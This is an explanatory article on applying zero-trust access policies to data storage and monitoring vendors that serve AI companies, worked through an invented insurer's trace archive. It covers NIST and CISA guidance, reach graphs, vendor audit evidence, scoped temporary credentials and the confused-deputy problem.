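# Zero-trust security policies for data storage and monitoring vendors in AI infrastructure

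## What zero trust asks of data storage and monitoring vendors

Zero trust is an approach to computer security in which a system decides each access request on evidence about the requester, never on where the request comes from or on past approval. It matters to companies that build or run artificial intelligence (AI) because they hand much of what they own to outside firms. A storage vendor holds a company's datasets, model files, logs or backups. A monitoring vendor collects or inspects records of how the company's systems behave. Both need some access to do their work, and an intruder who takes over either firm starts with that firm's access.

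The older approach put its defenses at the edge of the company network. A firewall kept strangers out, and a person or program that had logged in could reach many machines and files. Vendors often connected through a virtual private network, an encrypted link that placed their computers inside the network. *Zero Trust Architecture* (Rose, Borchert and colleagues, 2020) points out that under this model, attackers who cross the perimeter can move from one machine to the next unhindered. Cloud services and remote work also made the perimeter hard to identify, and a company that keeps its data with several providers has no single edge to defend.

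The ideas behind zero trust are older than the name. Rose and colleagues trace them to "black core," a US Defense Department strategy that concentrated on securing individual transactions, and to the Jericho Forum, which in 2004 publicized the limits of relying on a single static defense around a large network. John Kindervag, an analyst at the research firm Forrester, coined the term "zero trust" in 2010. Google built the best-known early version, BeyondCorp, for its own staff and described it publicly from 2014. Employees reached internal applications over the internet, and Google's systems checked the person and the device rather than whether the connection came from a Google office.

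The National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the US agency for technical standards, published the document by Rose and colleagues in August 2020 as Special Publication 800-207. It defines zero trust as a collection of concepts and ideas for minimizing uncertainty in "accurate, least privilege per-request access decisions" on "a network viewed as compromised." Least privilege means that each party gets only the access its task needs. The name "zero trust" is stronger than the definition, because minimizing uncertainty always leaves some doubt about the requester. The system grants access despite that doubt once the evidence is good enough.

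### What AI companies hand over

Training data is the text, images or other examples a model learns from, and it may include licensed material or details about private people. Weights are the numbers that training produces. Anyone who copies the weights can run the model without paying for the training and without the developer's controls on its use. Engineers also save copies of the weights, called checkpoints, at intervals during training, so a company may hold dozens of nearly finished models besides the one it sells.

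Other data accumulates once the model is in use. Prompts are the inputs that users and programs send to the model. An agent is a model that carries out tasks by calling other software, and a trace is the step-by-step record of one AI request or agent session. Traces often contain the prompt, the output and whatever the agent's tools returned, which might be a customer's file or a password. Embeddings are lists of numbers that represent the meaning of a passage or an image, and they are mostly used for search. People can't read them, but an attacker can often reconstruct much of the original text from them.

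Storage vendors include large cloud providers, which keep files of any kind, and specialists that host embedding databases or make nightly backups. They copy data between sites, index it, and delete it when the customer tells them to. Monitoring vendors use telemetry, the records a running system sends out about itself. Observability products collect logs, metrics and traces so engineers can find out why an agent was slow or wrong. Evaluation products score the agent's outputs, often with the help of a second model. Security products scan prompts and tool calls for attacks, and some can block them. A monitoring vendor that keeps traces for a month is also storing data, often on machines it rents from a cloud provider.

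Fernhill, an invented company, uses agents to process insurance claims. It keeps 10 million agent traces with a storage vendor. Each trace takes up about 200 kilobytes, enough for more than 30,000 words of plain text, so the archive totals 2 terabytes. A separate monitoring vendor receives a copy of each new trace while the agents work and checks it for failures. The traces contain claimants' names, medical letters and occasionally a database key that a tool returned by mistake. Copying the whole archive over a one-gigabit-per-second connection would take about four and a half hours.

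### NIST's seven tenets

Rose and colleagues set out seven tenets. They intend them for work inside an organization and for work with partner organizations, which brings vendors within their range, and they concede that a given company may not manage all seven in pure form. In plain words, with Fernhill as the case:

1. Every source of data and every computing service counts as a resource to protect. That takes in the trace archive, the live feed and the monitoring vendor's dashboard.
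2. The company secures all communication, wherever it travels. A request from Fernhill's own office must meet the same requirements as one from a vendor's data center.
3. Access lasts for one session and carries the least privilege that the task needs. Permission to read the archive gives a vendor no permission to read anything else.
4. The rules respond to circumstances. A decision can depend on the software version of the requesting machine, the hour, the requester's past behavior or reports of an attack under way, and the rules can be stricter for more sensitive data.
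5. The company monitors the condition of all the machines it owns and of those associated with it, and trusts none of them by default. It may refuse every connection from a machine that has known flaws or that it does not manage.
6. Checks on identity and permission come before access and recur during it, for instance when the requester asks for something new or acts out of pattern.
7. The company gathers as much information as possible about its machines, network and traffic, and uses it to improve its security.

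Collecting as much data as possible is in tension with least privilege when an outside firm collects it. Each extra field Fernhill sends to its monitoring vendor helps Fernhill learn more about its agents, but also gives the vendor more information about Fernhill's customers. Under NIST's text, the company decides how to balance the two.

### One request, step by step

Suppose the monitoring vendor's software has flagged a run of failed claims and needs last Tuesday's traces from the archive for comparison. Two components control its access. The policy decision point determines whether to allow the request, and the policy enforcement point lets it through or blocks it. Rose and colleagues divide the decision point into a policy engine, which makes the decision, and a policy administrator, which carries it out by sending commands to the enforcement point. In their design for companies that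 use several clouds, each data source has an enforcement point at its entrance. Fernhill's would therefore sit in front of the archive, at the storage vendor, while the decision point could run in a different cloud.

NIST's *Architecture and Builds* gives the order of events. Before any vendor asks for anything, the archive itself has to prove its identity and pass a check on its software and configuration. It then connects to the enforcement point, which becomes the only way in. From there the request takes this course:

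1. The vendor's software contacts the enforcement point and presents its identity and a credential, meaning a key, token or password that proves identity.
2. The enforcement point forwards both to the policy engine.
3. The engine collects whatever else Fernhill's policy calls for, such as the permissions of this account, the state of the machine behind it and current threat reports.
4. The decision point returns a yes or a no.
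5. On a yes, the enforcement point opens a session, and the software begins to read.

Checking continues throughout the session. The enforcement point reports what the software is doing and makes it re-authenticate at intervals. If the account starts requesting traces unrelated to its task, the decision point can order the session closed. To do this, the enforcement point must be able to read the requests, so it has to sit beside one end of the encrypted connection or receive readable copies from elsewhere.

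Ideally, the decision point would rule on every read. NIST concedes that this may be too demanding to do in real time, and that in most cases the enforcement point follows rules about which requests to allow, possibly with further rules about when to check again. Anyone judging a product that "verifies every request" therefore needs to know which requests go to the decision point and which are allowed by a local rule.

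Checking stops once a session passes the enforcement point. Rose and colleagues call the space behind that point an "implicit trust zone" and compare it to an airport, where passengers clear one security checkpoint and then wait at the gates with staff and crew, all trusted to the same degree. They recommend moving the checkpoint closer to the resource, which makes the zone smaller. If one enforcement point guards Fernhill's entire archive, an approved session can reach 10 million traces. If Fernhill divides the archive into 100 equal parts and puts a check in front of each, the same session can reach 100,000 traces, or 20 gigabytes. The zone cannot be eliminated, because some machine has to hold the data to deliver it.

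### Why vendors are a hard case

At Fernhill, that machine belongs to the storage vendor, whose servers, administrators and their tools are all behind the enforcement point. An administrator who logs in to repair a disk may never pass through Fernhill's enforcement point. With the monitoring vendor, the problem starts when data leaves Fernhill. Rose and colleagues point out that a decision point and its enforcement point cannot apply policy beyond their own position in the flow of traffic, so once a trace reaches the monitoring vendor, Fernhill's access rules no longer govern who opens it.

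A company can check its own laptops much more closely than a supplier's servers. In one design that Rose and colleagues describe, software on every company-issued machine directs its requests to the right enforcement point. This requires a strong device-management program, and few vendors would let a customer install such software across their servers. A portal-based design needs no installation, but it can examine a machine only when the machine connects, and can infer little about it. Many cloud-hosted products also don't support the customer's own security components, and for those Rose and colleagues recommend policies based on the requester's identity. Fernhill can then confirm that a request carries the monitoring vendor's credential, but it is harder to tell whether the request came from the vendor's own software or from an intruder who had stolen the credential.

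Most of the outsiders in NIST's examples are easier to handle than storage vendors. Technicians who service a building's heating and lighting, for example, get an internet connection, and the company hides all its other resources from them. A storage vendor can't work that way because its job is to hold the company's data. NIST's example of two organizations sharing a database is a closer match. The owner gives the partner's staff access only to the database, either by creating accounts for them or by joining a common identity system with the partner. The owner can then control who reaches the database, but the partner still manages its own hiring, laptops and internal passwords.

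A vendor policy therefore relies on two kinds of assurance. Fernhill can itself check each request that crosses a boundary it controls, which gives it much firmer assurance than it has about what happens inside the vendor. There it depends on contracts, third-party audits, and technical measures such as encryption that reduce how much it needs to trust the vendor.

### The guidance in force

SP 800-207 sets out the principles, and NIST has since added a practical guide. *Implementing a Zero Trust Architecture* (Borchert, Howell and colleagues, 2025) describes 19 working examples that NIST built in a laboratory with 24 technology companies. The guide, published in final form in June 2025 as Special Publication 1800-35, covers conventional office computing, meaning laptops, desktops, servers, mobile devices and other systems with credentials. It does not cover discovering and classifying data,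 which is a gap for a company like Fernhill that has to know which of its traces contain medical letters. Borchert and colleagues also stress that zero trust is "not a set of technical specifications that can be complied with," so a vendor that advertises zero-trust compliance is claiming to meet a specification that NIST has not written.

Organizations usually measure their progress toward zero trust against the *Zero Trust Maturity Model* from the US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA). The current version, 2.0, dates from April 2023. CISA wrote it for federal agencies, which a 2021 executive order required to plan for zero trust, and recommends that other organizations consider it too. The model divides the work into five pillars: identity, devices, networks, applications and workloads, and data. Three capabilities span all five: visibility and analytics, automation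 and orchestration, and governance. An organization rates itself in each pillar on a four-stage scale. The last column below applies these stages to the key a vendor uses to open Fernhill's archive.

| Stage | What CISA looks for | The vendor's key at Fernhill |
|---|---|---|
| Traditional | Manual configuration; least privilege only at the time of setup | An engineer created the key when the contract began, and nobody has narrowed it since |
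| Initial | First automation; some changes to privileges after setup; a combined view of internal systems | Fernhill trims the key's permissions when a project ends |
| Advanced | Automated controls where applicable; privileges that follow risk assessments; a growing view that includes externally hosted resources | A poor risk assessment of the vendor leads to tighter permissions |
| Optimal | Full automation; just-in-time, just-enough access; continuous monitoring | The vendor receives a short-lived token, which expires by itself within minutes or hours, for one task |

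The key in the first row gives standing access, which stays open whether or not anyone is using it. The table also shows that CISA asks for a view of internal systems at the Initial stage but adds externally hosted resources only at the Advanced stage. An organization can therefore reach the Initial stage while seeing little of what its vendors hold.

In January 2026, the National Security Agency (NSA) issued the Department of Defense's *Zero Trust Implementation Guideline Primer*, which lists SP 800-207 and CISA's model among its foundations. Organizations covered by the NSA's guidelines must reach the "target level" of maturity by fiscal year 2027, according to ITPro's *Is your zero trust model prepared for modern threats?*, which cites old infrastructure as the most persistent obstacle.

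Guidance on combining zero trust with AI is newer and less settled. The May 2026 agenda of NIST's *Cyber AI Profile COI Working Sessions* (2026) included a discussion of zero trust, as part of an effort to extend the technical content of NIST's cybersecurity profile for AI. On April 30, the NSA (2026), Australia's cyber security center and other agencies released "Careful Adoption of Agentic AI Services." According to ExecutiveGov, the guidance groups the risks of AI agents into privilege, design and configuration, behavior, structure and accountability. Privilege and accountability apply most directly to vendors, because they hold access on a customer's behalf and the customer may struggle to reconstruct what they did with it.

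HSToday's *NSA's AISC Releases Joint Guidance on the Risks and Best Practices* describes a separate information sheet on AI data security from agencies in the United States, Australia, New Zealand and the United Kingdom. Its main readers include system owners and administrators. The most recent guidance concerns attackers who use AI. Eddy (2026), in *CISA calls for faster containment of agentic AI intrusions*, reported on December 3 that CISA had issued this defensive guidance for government agencies and critical infrastructure. Outside government, Campbell's *Zero Trust for AI Systems* (2026) proposed a reference architecture that covers several subjects, including the supply chain of models.

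Adoption of zero trust lags behind the guidance, even where the government has required it. The Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal agencies for Congress, reviewed the plans of 22 civilian agencies in *Agencies Need to Fully Address Federal Guidance as They Refine Zero Trust* (2026). As of August 2026, 17 had not fully addressed the guidance, and officials gave limited staffing and funding among their reasons. GAO measured the agencies against CISA's maturity levels and NIST's migration steps. Several of its 40 recommendations concern one of the earliest NIST steps, which is to identify the actors in a system, meaning the people and software accounts that can request access. GAO told the departments of Agriculture, Education, Energy, and Health and Human Services to finish doing this for their own systems. An agency that has not finished may have vendor accounts that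 no rule covers because nobody has recorded that they exist.

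## Listing what each vendor holds and can reach

A company can write an access rule only for an account it knows about, so a vendor policy starts with an inventory. Many inventories are incomplete. In SecurityScorecard's *2026 Supply Chain Cybersecurity Trends Report* (2026), 78% of organizations said their security programs covered less than half of their vendors. SecurityScorecard sells vendor ratings, so it has a reason to publicize that figure, but GAO also found unfinished lists of accounts at federal agencies.

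For each vendor, the inventory should record five things:

1. The data the vendor holds. An entry that reads "logs" is too vague, because one log may contain only error codes and another a claimant's medical letters.
2. The credentials it holds. These include keys that engineers created by hand and permissions that employees granted to an outside application.
3. The software it runs inside the company's systems. Such a program has the permissions of the account it runs under, and whoever controls the vendor's updates can change what the program does.
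4. Its position in the path of live traffic. If prompts pass through a vendor's servers, the vendor can read or alter them. Zero data retention, a promise not to keep prompts and responses after processing them, doesn't change that.
5. Its authority to change or stop things, such as deleting files, blocking requests or switching off an agent.

For the data entries, the Atlantic Council's *Securing AI Data Supply Chain* (2025) recommends mapping each data component of the AI supply chain to existing cybersecurity practices. It also recommends "know your supplier" checks, which establish whether the other firms in the chain deal with both ordinary and AI-specific data risks.

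Suppose that Fernhill has a third vendor that screens prompts for attacks. Its inventory might look like this:

| | Storage vendor | Monitoring vendor | Screening vendor |
|---|---|---|---|
| Data held | 10 million traces | Copies of the last 30 days' traces | None after each check |
| Credentials held | None on record | One read-only key to the archive | One key to Fernhill's account with its model provider |
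| Software inside Fernhill | An upload program on the agents' servers | None; Fernhill's own code sends the traces | None |
| Position in live traffic | None | None; it works from copies | Every prompt passes through it |
| Authority | Can delete or withhold the archive | None | Can block any prompt |

The screening vendor keeps no data, yet it can halt every claim that Fernhill's agents are working on.

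### Calculating reach

A vendor's reach is everything an intruder could read, change or stop after taking over that vendor, either directly or by using what they find there. The inventory covers only the direct part. To find the rest, Fernhill can draw a graph whose nodes (points) are vendors, credentials and assets such as databases. An edge (arrow) from x to y means that whoever controls x can access y. Edges run from a vendor to each key it stores, from a key to each asset that accepts it, and from a dataset to every working key in it.

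The reach of a vendor v is every node that Fernhill can arrive at by following edges from v. The calculation starts with a set S₀ that contains only v. Each round then adds every node that is one edge away from the set:

Sₙ₊₁ = Sₙ ∪ {y : x → y for some x in Sₙ}

When a round adds nothing, the calculation is finished, and the set without v is the vendor's reach.

The monitoring vendor is a good test because its only credential is a read-only key, though it also keeps copies of traces. Fernhill searches the archive and finds keys in 200 traces, or one in every 50,000. Most of the keys are repeats or have expired, but two different ones still work.

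| Round | New nodes | Why an intruder can open them |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Archive key | The monitoring vendor stores it |
| 2 | Trace archive | The archive key opens it |
| 3 | Claims-database key, email key | Tools returned both by mistake, and the traces recorded them |
| 4 | Claims database, email service | The two keys open them |
| 5 | Payment key | An engineer left it in a settings table in the claims database |
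| 6 | Payment system | The payment key opens it |
| 7 | None | |

The inventory lists one key and one archive for this vendor, but the vendor can reach eight nodes. The first key is read-only, which restricts what an intruder can do in the archive but not what they can do with other keys they find there. If the key to the claims database permits changes, an intruder who began with read-only access could alter a claim and then pay it.

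Fernhill can also use the graph to decide what to fix. Canceling the archive key may achieve little, because the monitoring vendor still has 30 days of traces, which may also contain the claims-database key. Replacing the claims-database key, and stopping the tools from returning the new one, removes four of the eight nodes and closes the path from the storage vendor's archive to the payment system. But the storage vendor may still have another path, because its upload program runs on the servers where the agents use the new key. To find every such path, Fernhill can follow the edges backward from the payment system and list every vendor whose takeover would endanger it.

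The graph should also include each vendor's own suppliers. Attackers tampered with the open-source AI tool LiteLLM in March 2026, and their version stayed online for 40 minutes (Hinton, 2026, *One In Three AI Suppliers Flagged For Critical Flaws*). Mercor, which supplies AI training data, installed it and later reported a breach. Mercor's customers had never chosen LiteLLM. Customers often can't identify these indirect suppliers themselves. The Global Cyber Security Capacity Centre (2026) at Oxford found that dependence on other firms' infrastructure and models makes it hard to trace where components come from and who is accountable for them.

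The calculation gives a worst case because it assumes that the intruder finds every key and that nothing else prevents its use. If Fernhill's policy decision point refuses the claims-database key whenever it comes from an unfamiliar machine, Fernhill can delete that key's edge from the graph, preferably after testing the refusal. A missing edge makes the calculation understate what an intruder can reach, and this error is harder to notice because the graph still looks complete.

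### A path outside the vendor list

On April 19, 2026, Vercel (2026), a cloud hosting company, published a bulletin about an intruder in its internal systems. It traced the intrusion to Context.ai, a small company whose AI tool one Vercel employee had used. From the two companies' statements, the path ran as follows:

1. The intruder broke into Context.ai's cloud systems and probably stole OAuth tokens there. OAuth is a standard that lets a person authorize one application to act inside another without handing over a password. The application receives a token instead.
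2. One token let the intruder into Vercel's Google Workspace, which provides email and documents, and the intruder took over the employee's account.
3. That account opened the employee's Vercel account, and from there the intruder moved into an internal Vercel environment.
4. The intruder listed and decrypted customers' environment variables, which are settings that an application reads as it runs.

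Vercel lets customers mark a variable as "sensitive," which prevents anyone from reading it back. The intruder obtained variables without that mark. Vercel's term for these, "non-sensitive," referred to how it stored them, and they could include database passwords and signing keys. Vercel told customers to replace such values first. It also warned that deleting a project or an account would not be enough, because a stolen key may still give access to the system it was made for.

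The consequences reached at least as far as the customers of Vercel's customers. AI Stats, a Vercel customer that issues keys to its own users, replaced its internal secrets. Its *Security Notice* (2026) reported no evidence of access to user data but recommended that all AI Stats customers replace their keys.

A list of Vercel's suppliers would not have included Context.ai, where this path began. According to Context.ai's *Security Update* (2026), Vercel was not a customer, but at least one Vercel employee had signed up for its consumer product with a work account and granted it "Allow All" permissions, which Vercel's settings appear to have permitted. Context.ai has an interest in pointing to those settings. Vercel's bulletin confirms that the employee used the tool but doesn't discuss the permissions.

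Vercel may also have missed a warning because it had no relationship with Context.ai. Context.ai discovered the break-in in March, hired the security firm CrowdStrike and informed one customer it had identified as affected. It learned of the likely token theft only in April, partly from Vercel. Trend Micro, a security company, dates the start of the break-in to about February, when a program that steals saved logins infected Context.ai.

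An inventory compiled from contracts and invoices would miss a free tool like the Context.ai application. A company also needs to list the outside applications employees have connected to their work accounts, the keys its engineers have issued and the outside addresses its servers contact. Vercel published the application's identifier and urged Google Workspace administrators to look for it, because its compromise may have affected hundreds of users across many organizations. Administrators can review all connected applications the same way and require approval before an employee connects a new one.

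### Tiers

Once Fernhill knows what each vendor can reach, it can apply stricter rules to vendors with greater reach. It should set each vendor's tier by the most valuable node that vendor can reach. A vendor that can reach 40 files of test data is less dangerous than one that can reach the payment system, even though the first can reach more nodes.

| Tier | What the vendor can reach | Fernhill's rules |
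|---|---|---|
| Low | No customer data, no working keys and nothing that could stop claims | Questionnaire; new calculation once a year |
| Middle | Customer data, but no keys to other systems | An independent audit of the service Fernhill uses; new calculation every quarter |
| High | Keys to other systems, or the power to change or stop claims | The middle-tier rules; a named engineer approves each new permission; monthly search for keys in the data; a rehearsed plan for disconnecting the vendor |

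The monitoring vendor belongs in the high tier because of its calculated reach, although its contract alone would put it in the middle tier. The screening vendor is also in the high tier because it can block prompts. Fernhill can move the monitoring vendor down by replacing the exposed keys and keeping new ones out of the traces. Engineers who work with a vendor therefore have a practical reason to reduce its reach, since a lower tier means fewer approvals to wait for.

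Fernhill should recalculate a vendor's tier whenever the vendor receives a new credential or a new kind of data, because a single addition can change the tier. A yearly review could leave a vendor in the wrong tier for months.

### Evidence about a vendor's security

A vendor's reach measures how much damage a takeover could do. To judge how likely a takeover is, buyers usually rely on four kinds of evidence.

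| Evidence | What it examines | Period | What it cannot show |
|---|---|---|---|
| Questionnaire | The vendor's account of its own practices | The day of the answers | Whether the answers are true |
| SOC 2 report | Controls on a particular system | One date (Type I) or several months (Type II) | The state of other systems, or of this one afterward |
| ISO 27001 certificate | The vendor's process for managing security risks | Usually three years, with yearly check audits | How well a particular control worked |
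| Outside scan | Machines and records visible from the internet | The day of the scan, or a recent window | Internal permissions and the keys inside stored data |

Questionnaires take little effort, and a buyer can use them to ask about things an outsider can't see, such as how many staff can open a customer's traces. But the buyer has to rely on the vendor's own account. Contract disclosures are also self-descriptions, and DataGrail, a privacy software company, compared those of 2,400 vendors with their product documentation, code repositories, software connections and marketing. VentureBeat's *DataGrail report finds your vendor may be sending data to AI models* describes a growing gap between AI vendors' contracts and their practice. A buyer can make the same comparison for one vendor in an afternoon.

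An outside auditor writes a SOC 2 report, using criteria set by the American Institute of Certified Public Accountants for security, availability, processing integrity, confidentiality or privacy. The vendor's management describes a system and asserts that its controls meet the vendor's commitments to customers, and the auditor gives an opinion on that assertion. The *Comparison of SOC 1, SOC 2, and SOC for Cybersecurity Examinations* (2022) explains that the examination generally covers the system that provides a service rather than the whole company. Because the vendor writes the commitments, a clean opinion doesn't mean they are strict enough for Fernhill's medical letters.

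The vendor may also "carve out" its subcontractors, which excludes their controls from the examination. If Fernhill's monitoring vendor rents storage from a cloud provider and carves that provider out, the report covers the monitoring software but not the provider's protection of the disks that hold the traces. Fernhill would also need the provider's report.

A SOC 2 Type I report gives an opinion on the design of the controls on a single date. A Type II report also covers whether the controls worked over a period of at least three months, and typically six to twelve, according to arc42's *SOC 2*. It also includes the auditor's tests and their results, so a buyer can see which controls failed. The *2025 SOC 2 Type 1 Report* (2025) from METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, is therefore weaker evidence than a Type II report on the same controls would be.

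Type II reports also go out of date. AWS's *Spring 2026 SOC 1, 2, and 3 reports are now available* (2026) announced reports on 188 of Amazon's cloud services for the year ending March 31, 2026. A buyer who reads them in December has no audited evidence about the previous eight months, and must also check that the services it uses are among the 188. Auditors warn against applying their conclusions to later periods. The report from OVHcloud (2025), another cloud provider, cautions that controls may become inadequate as conditions change.

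ISO 27001 is an international standard for running a security program. To earn a certificate, a vendor identifies its risks, chooses controls to treat them, and shows an outside certification body that it reviews and corrects the program. The certificate states which offices, teams or services it covers, and a vendor can choose a narrow scope. The certificate doesn't include test results. Buyers can learn more by requesting the statement of applicability, in which the vendor lists the controls it has adopted and justifies those it has left out.

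Both documents depend on the independence of the people who check them. In March 2026, the anonymous writer DeepDelver accused the compliance software company Delve of producing fake evidence and writing auditors' conclusions for firms that approved them without real review (*Delve*, 2026). IANS's *Delve Allegations Expose Weak Points in Modern Compliance* (2026) reports that the accusations covered both SOC 2 and ISO 27001, and warns that liability for flawed certifications may fall on the companies that relied on them. Delve disputes the claims. Inc.'s *The Delve Scandal* reports that Delve attributes similarities between reports to standard industry templates, and that several customers have announced moves to rival platforms. The allegations remain unproven, but a buyer can guard against this problem by checking that the auditor is licensed and the certifier is accredited.

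Outside scans need no cooperation from the vendor, so they can cover thousands of companies. On November 10, 2026, the ratings company Black Kite published a scan of 18,160 AI suppliers and flagged a critical unpatched flaw at 34.2% of them, or about 6,200 companies. Hinton explains that Black Kite identified the software version each system was running and compared it with lists of known flaws. Black Kite did not test whether an attacker could use the flaws, and its research chief, Ferhat Dikbiyik, called each flag "potential exposure, not a confirmed hole." A supplier can also repair a flaw without changing the version number, so some flagged systems may already be fixed.

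Black Kite did check directly for one flaw, Rapid Reset, which lets an attacker knock a service offline if a particular web feature is on. It had flagged 2,902 companies based on version numbers. It confirmed exposure at 963, found the feature switched off at 1,059 and could not check the other 880. Between 33% and 64% of the flagged companies were therefore exposed. That range can't simply be applied to the 34.2% figure, because Rapid Reset depends on a setting that other flaws may not need. Dikbiyik called it "the stricter case" and described no similar test for the others.

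Black Kite sells ratings based on such scans, and its report recommends continuous monitoring of suppliers, a service the company offers. Some insurers use its scores to decide whether to cover a company, so a supplier that is wrongly flagged could lose its insurance. Black Kite did publish the Rapid Reset recheck, which counts in its favor. The 34.2% figure is still more useful for deciding what to ask suppliers than for measuring how many an attacker could enter.

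The same scan found employee logins from 6.8% of the suppliers in records stolen by malware. The rate was 19.9% among cloud solution providers and 4.1% among developers of models and platforms. Company size may explain part of the difference. The rate rose from 1.7% at companies with ten or fewer employees to 60% at those with more than 1,000, and Black Kite has not calculated it per employee. If one of Fernhill's vendors appears in such records, Fernhill should ask whether the login still works and which of Fernhill's assets it opens, since the answer could add an edge to the graph.

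## Setting access rules for stored data

The monitoring vendor's read-only key opens Fernhill's whole archive, but the vendor needs much less access. It already has copies of the last 30 days' traces, so it opens the archive only to compare a new run of failed claims with an older one.

Suppose the archive covers 100 days, with a folder of 100,000 traces for each day, and the vendor needs the folder for September 15, 2026. Fernhill could replace the key with this rule:

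```
who         the vendor's program "trace-compare",
            working for customer number 12345
may         list and read files
folder      traces/2026-09-15/
network     the vendor's two registered addresses
token       expires after one hour
rule ends   December 12, 2026
rate        10,000 traces an hour
otherwise   refuse, and record the attempt
```

An engineer still has to translate this into the storage vendor's policy language, but a manager or an auditor can read the plain version and check the translation against it.

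### The rule, line by line

The "who" line names a program. A workload is a running program, and its workload identity is one that the platform running it can confirm. A shared key proves only that the caller has the key. If five programs and an engineer's laptop all use one key, the archive's log shows a single caller, and canceling the key stops all six. With workload identity, the vendor's cloud platform signs a statement about which program is calling, so Fernhill can admit the comparison program and refuse the vendor's other software. The customer number prevents the vendor from using Fernhill's access while working for another customer.

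Most storage services have separate permissions for listing, reading, writing and deleting files. The comparison program has to list the folder to find the files in it. File names can give away information, so Fernhill shouldn't put claimants' names in them. An intruder without write permission can't alter a trace to hide a mistake or plant a file for another program to open.

The folder line works only if Fernhill has sorted its files to match vendors' tasks. If it kept all its traces in one folder, an engineer would have to either give a vendor access to the whole folder or write a rule for each file.

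The network line blocks a stolen token used from another computer. It does not protect against an intruder already working from the vendor's servers. It is also weak if the vendor shares its outgoing addresses with other customers of the same cloud provider, because their requests would pass this check too.

Two lines set time limits. The token expires after an hour, but the program can request another for as long as the rule exists, so without an end date the vendor would have standing access to the folder. The comparison should take a day or two, and the rule ends after a week.

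The rate limit caps how much data an intruder could copy before anyone notices. Cloud permission policies generally have no setting for this limit, so Fernhill would have to count reads at a gateway in front of the archive.

The last line denies any request that no rule allows. On most cloud platforms, permissions are cumulative, so a narrow new rule doesn't restrict a vendor that still has a broad old one. Fernhill gets no benefit from this rule until it cancels the archive key.

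A customer can restrict a shareable link to files in Azure, Microsoft's cloud, by resource, operation, network and time period (Microsoft, 2023). These limits correspond to lines in Fernhill's rule. However, an ordinary link of this kind doesn't identify the caller, so anyone who obtains it and meets its limits can use it.

### Datasets and weights

The same lines work for other stores, with different values. A company that labels training images needs to read one batch of images and add its labels to a separate folder. It shouldn't be able to change the images, because altered images can change what the model learns.

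Model weights are harder to protect with time limits. A model with 70 billion parameters, stored at two bytes each, takes up 140 gigabytes. A one-gigabit-per-second connection can copy that in about 19 minutes, before a one-hour token expires. The rate limit has to count bytes rather than files, because a whole model may be stored in a handful of files. If a vendor only needs to test the model, the developer can let the vendor send prompts to a running copy without giving it access to the weights.

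Programs that make backups mostly need to add files. The storage vendor's upload program, which runs on Fernhill's servers, should have permission to add traces but not to read, replace or delete them. An intruder who took over the program could then add false traces to the archive but couldn't use the program's permission to read the real ones. When Fernhill has to restore a backup, an engineer can turn on a separate rule for that job.

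These rules don't apply to the storage vendor's administrators. Fernhill can restrict them only by other means, such as encrypting the files with keys the vendor doesn't hold.

### Exchanging an identity for a token

Amazon's cloud, AWS, has a standard procedure for giving a vendor temporary access. Fernhill would create a role, which is a set of permissions that an approved outsider can take on for a limited time. AWS tells customers to use a role and not to give a vendor a user account with long-term credentials. Fernhill and the vendor set up the role once:

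1. The vendor gives Fernhill its AWS account number and a customer number that it uses for no other customer.
2. Fernhill creates the role and attaches two policies. The trust policy states who may take on the role, and the permission policy states what the role allows.
3. Fernhill sends the vendor the role's name.

From then on, the vendor's program obtains a token whenever it needs one:

1. The platform that runs the program supplies it with signed proof of its identity. The program doesn't have to store a password or a permanent key.
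2. The program sends this proof to AWS's token service, along with the role's name and Fernhill's customer number.
3. The service compares all three with the trust policy. If they match, it returns a temporary credential.
4. The program presents the credential with each read. The archive checks that it is still valid and that the rule covers the file, the operation and the network address.
5. Shortly before the hour is up, the program goes through the exchange again.

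AWS's sample trust policy approves the vendor's entire account, so any identity in that account with permission to request roles could take on this role. Fernhill should name the comparison program's own identity instead. If the program runs on another company's cloud, the token service can accept a signed statement from that cloud, as long as Fernhill has registered the cloud as a trusted issuer.

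Microsoft recommends that its storage links expire within an hour. To see the effect of this limit, suppose an intruder steals a credential at a random moment and copies traces over a one-gigabit connection, with no rate limit or network restriction.

| | 90-day key | One-hour token |
|---|---|---|
| Average life left when stolen | 45 days | 30 minutes |
| Traces copied if the whole archive is open | All 10 million, in about four and a half hours | About 1.1 million |
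| Traces copied if one folder is open | All 100,000, in under three minutes | Usually all 100,000, in under three minutes |
| Intruder stays inside the vendor's live system | Reads until someone cancels the key | Obtains new tokens until someone blocks the program or the rule ends |

The folder line protects far more traces from a fast intruder than the token's expiry does. Expiry is most useful against someone who finds an old credential in a log, a backup or published code. The copy is useless after an hour, even if nobody at Fernhill or the vendor learns that it leaked.

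An intruder who controls the comparison program doesn't need an old copy of a token. The platform will keep confirming the program's identity, and the token service will keep issuing tokens, because each request comes from the right program at the right address with the right customer number. Even if Fernhill shortens the token's life to five minutes, the intruder can still get new ones. The limits on operations, folder and rate still apply to the intruder, as does the rule's end date.

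### The confused deputy

A vendor that serves many customers can also misuse access without any intruder in its systems. In the confused-deputy problem, someone without permission to do a thing gets a more privileged party to do it. AWS's *The confused deputy problem* explains this with a monitoring company whose customers each give it a role. At Fernhill, the attack would go like this:

1. Fernhill gives its monitoring vendor the name of a role that opens the archive.
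2. An attacker signs up with the same vendor as an ordinary customer. When the vendor asks for the name of a role, the attacker enters Fernhill's. Role names aren't secret, and the attacker may have seen this one or guessed it.
3. The vendor's software requests the role in order to collect what it takes to be the attacker's data.
4. The token service sees a request from a program that Fernhill trusts, and issues a token.
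5. The software reads Fernhill's traces and displays them on the attacker's dashboard.

The attacker never handles a credential. The token service lacks information about which customer the vendor is acting for, and checking the vendor's identity more strictly wouldn't help because that identity is genuine.

Each customer has a number, which AWS calls an external ID. When the vendor's software requests access to a customer's role, it attaches the number of the customer it is working for. Fernhill's trust policy accepts only Fernhill's number, 12345. If an attacker with customer number 67890 gets the vendor's software to request Fernhill's role, the request carries 67890 and the token service refuses it.

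The vendor has to assign these numbers itself, because the protection depends on customers being unable to change the number the vendor sends. If customers could choose their own, the attacker would enter 12345 along with Fernhill's role name. Keeping the number secret matters less. AWS doesn't treat the external ID as a secret, and anyone with permission to view the role can see it.

FireMon's *Advanced Techniques for Defending AWS ExternalID and Cross-Account AssumeRole Access* cites an older survey by the security firm Praetorian, in which 37% of 90 vendors had not implemented the external ID correctly. The current rate may be lower, but Fernhill can test its own vendor by asking it to request the role once with the correct external ID and once without it. The second request should fail. AWS advises vendors to run the same test on every new customer's role and, if the second request succeeds,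 to refuse to store the role's name until the customer has corrected the policy.

An external ID stops a dishonest customer, but not an intruder who controls the vendor's software, because the intruder can attach any customer's number.

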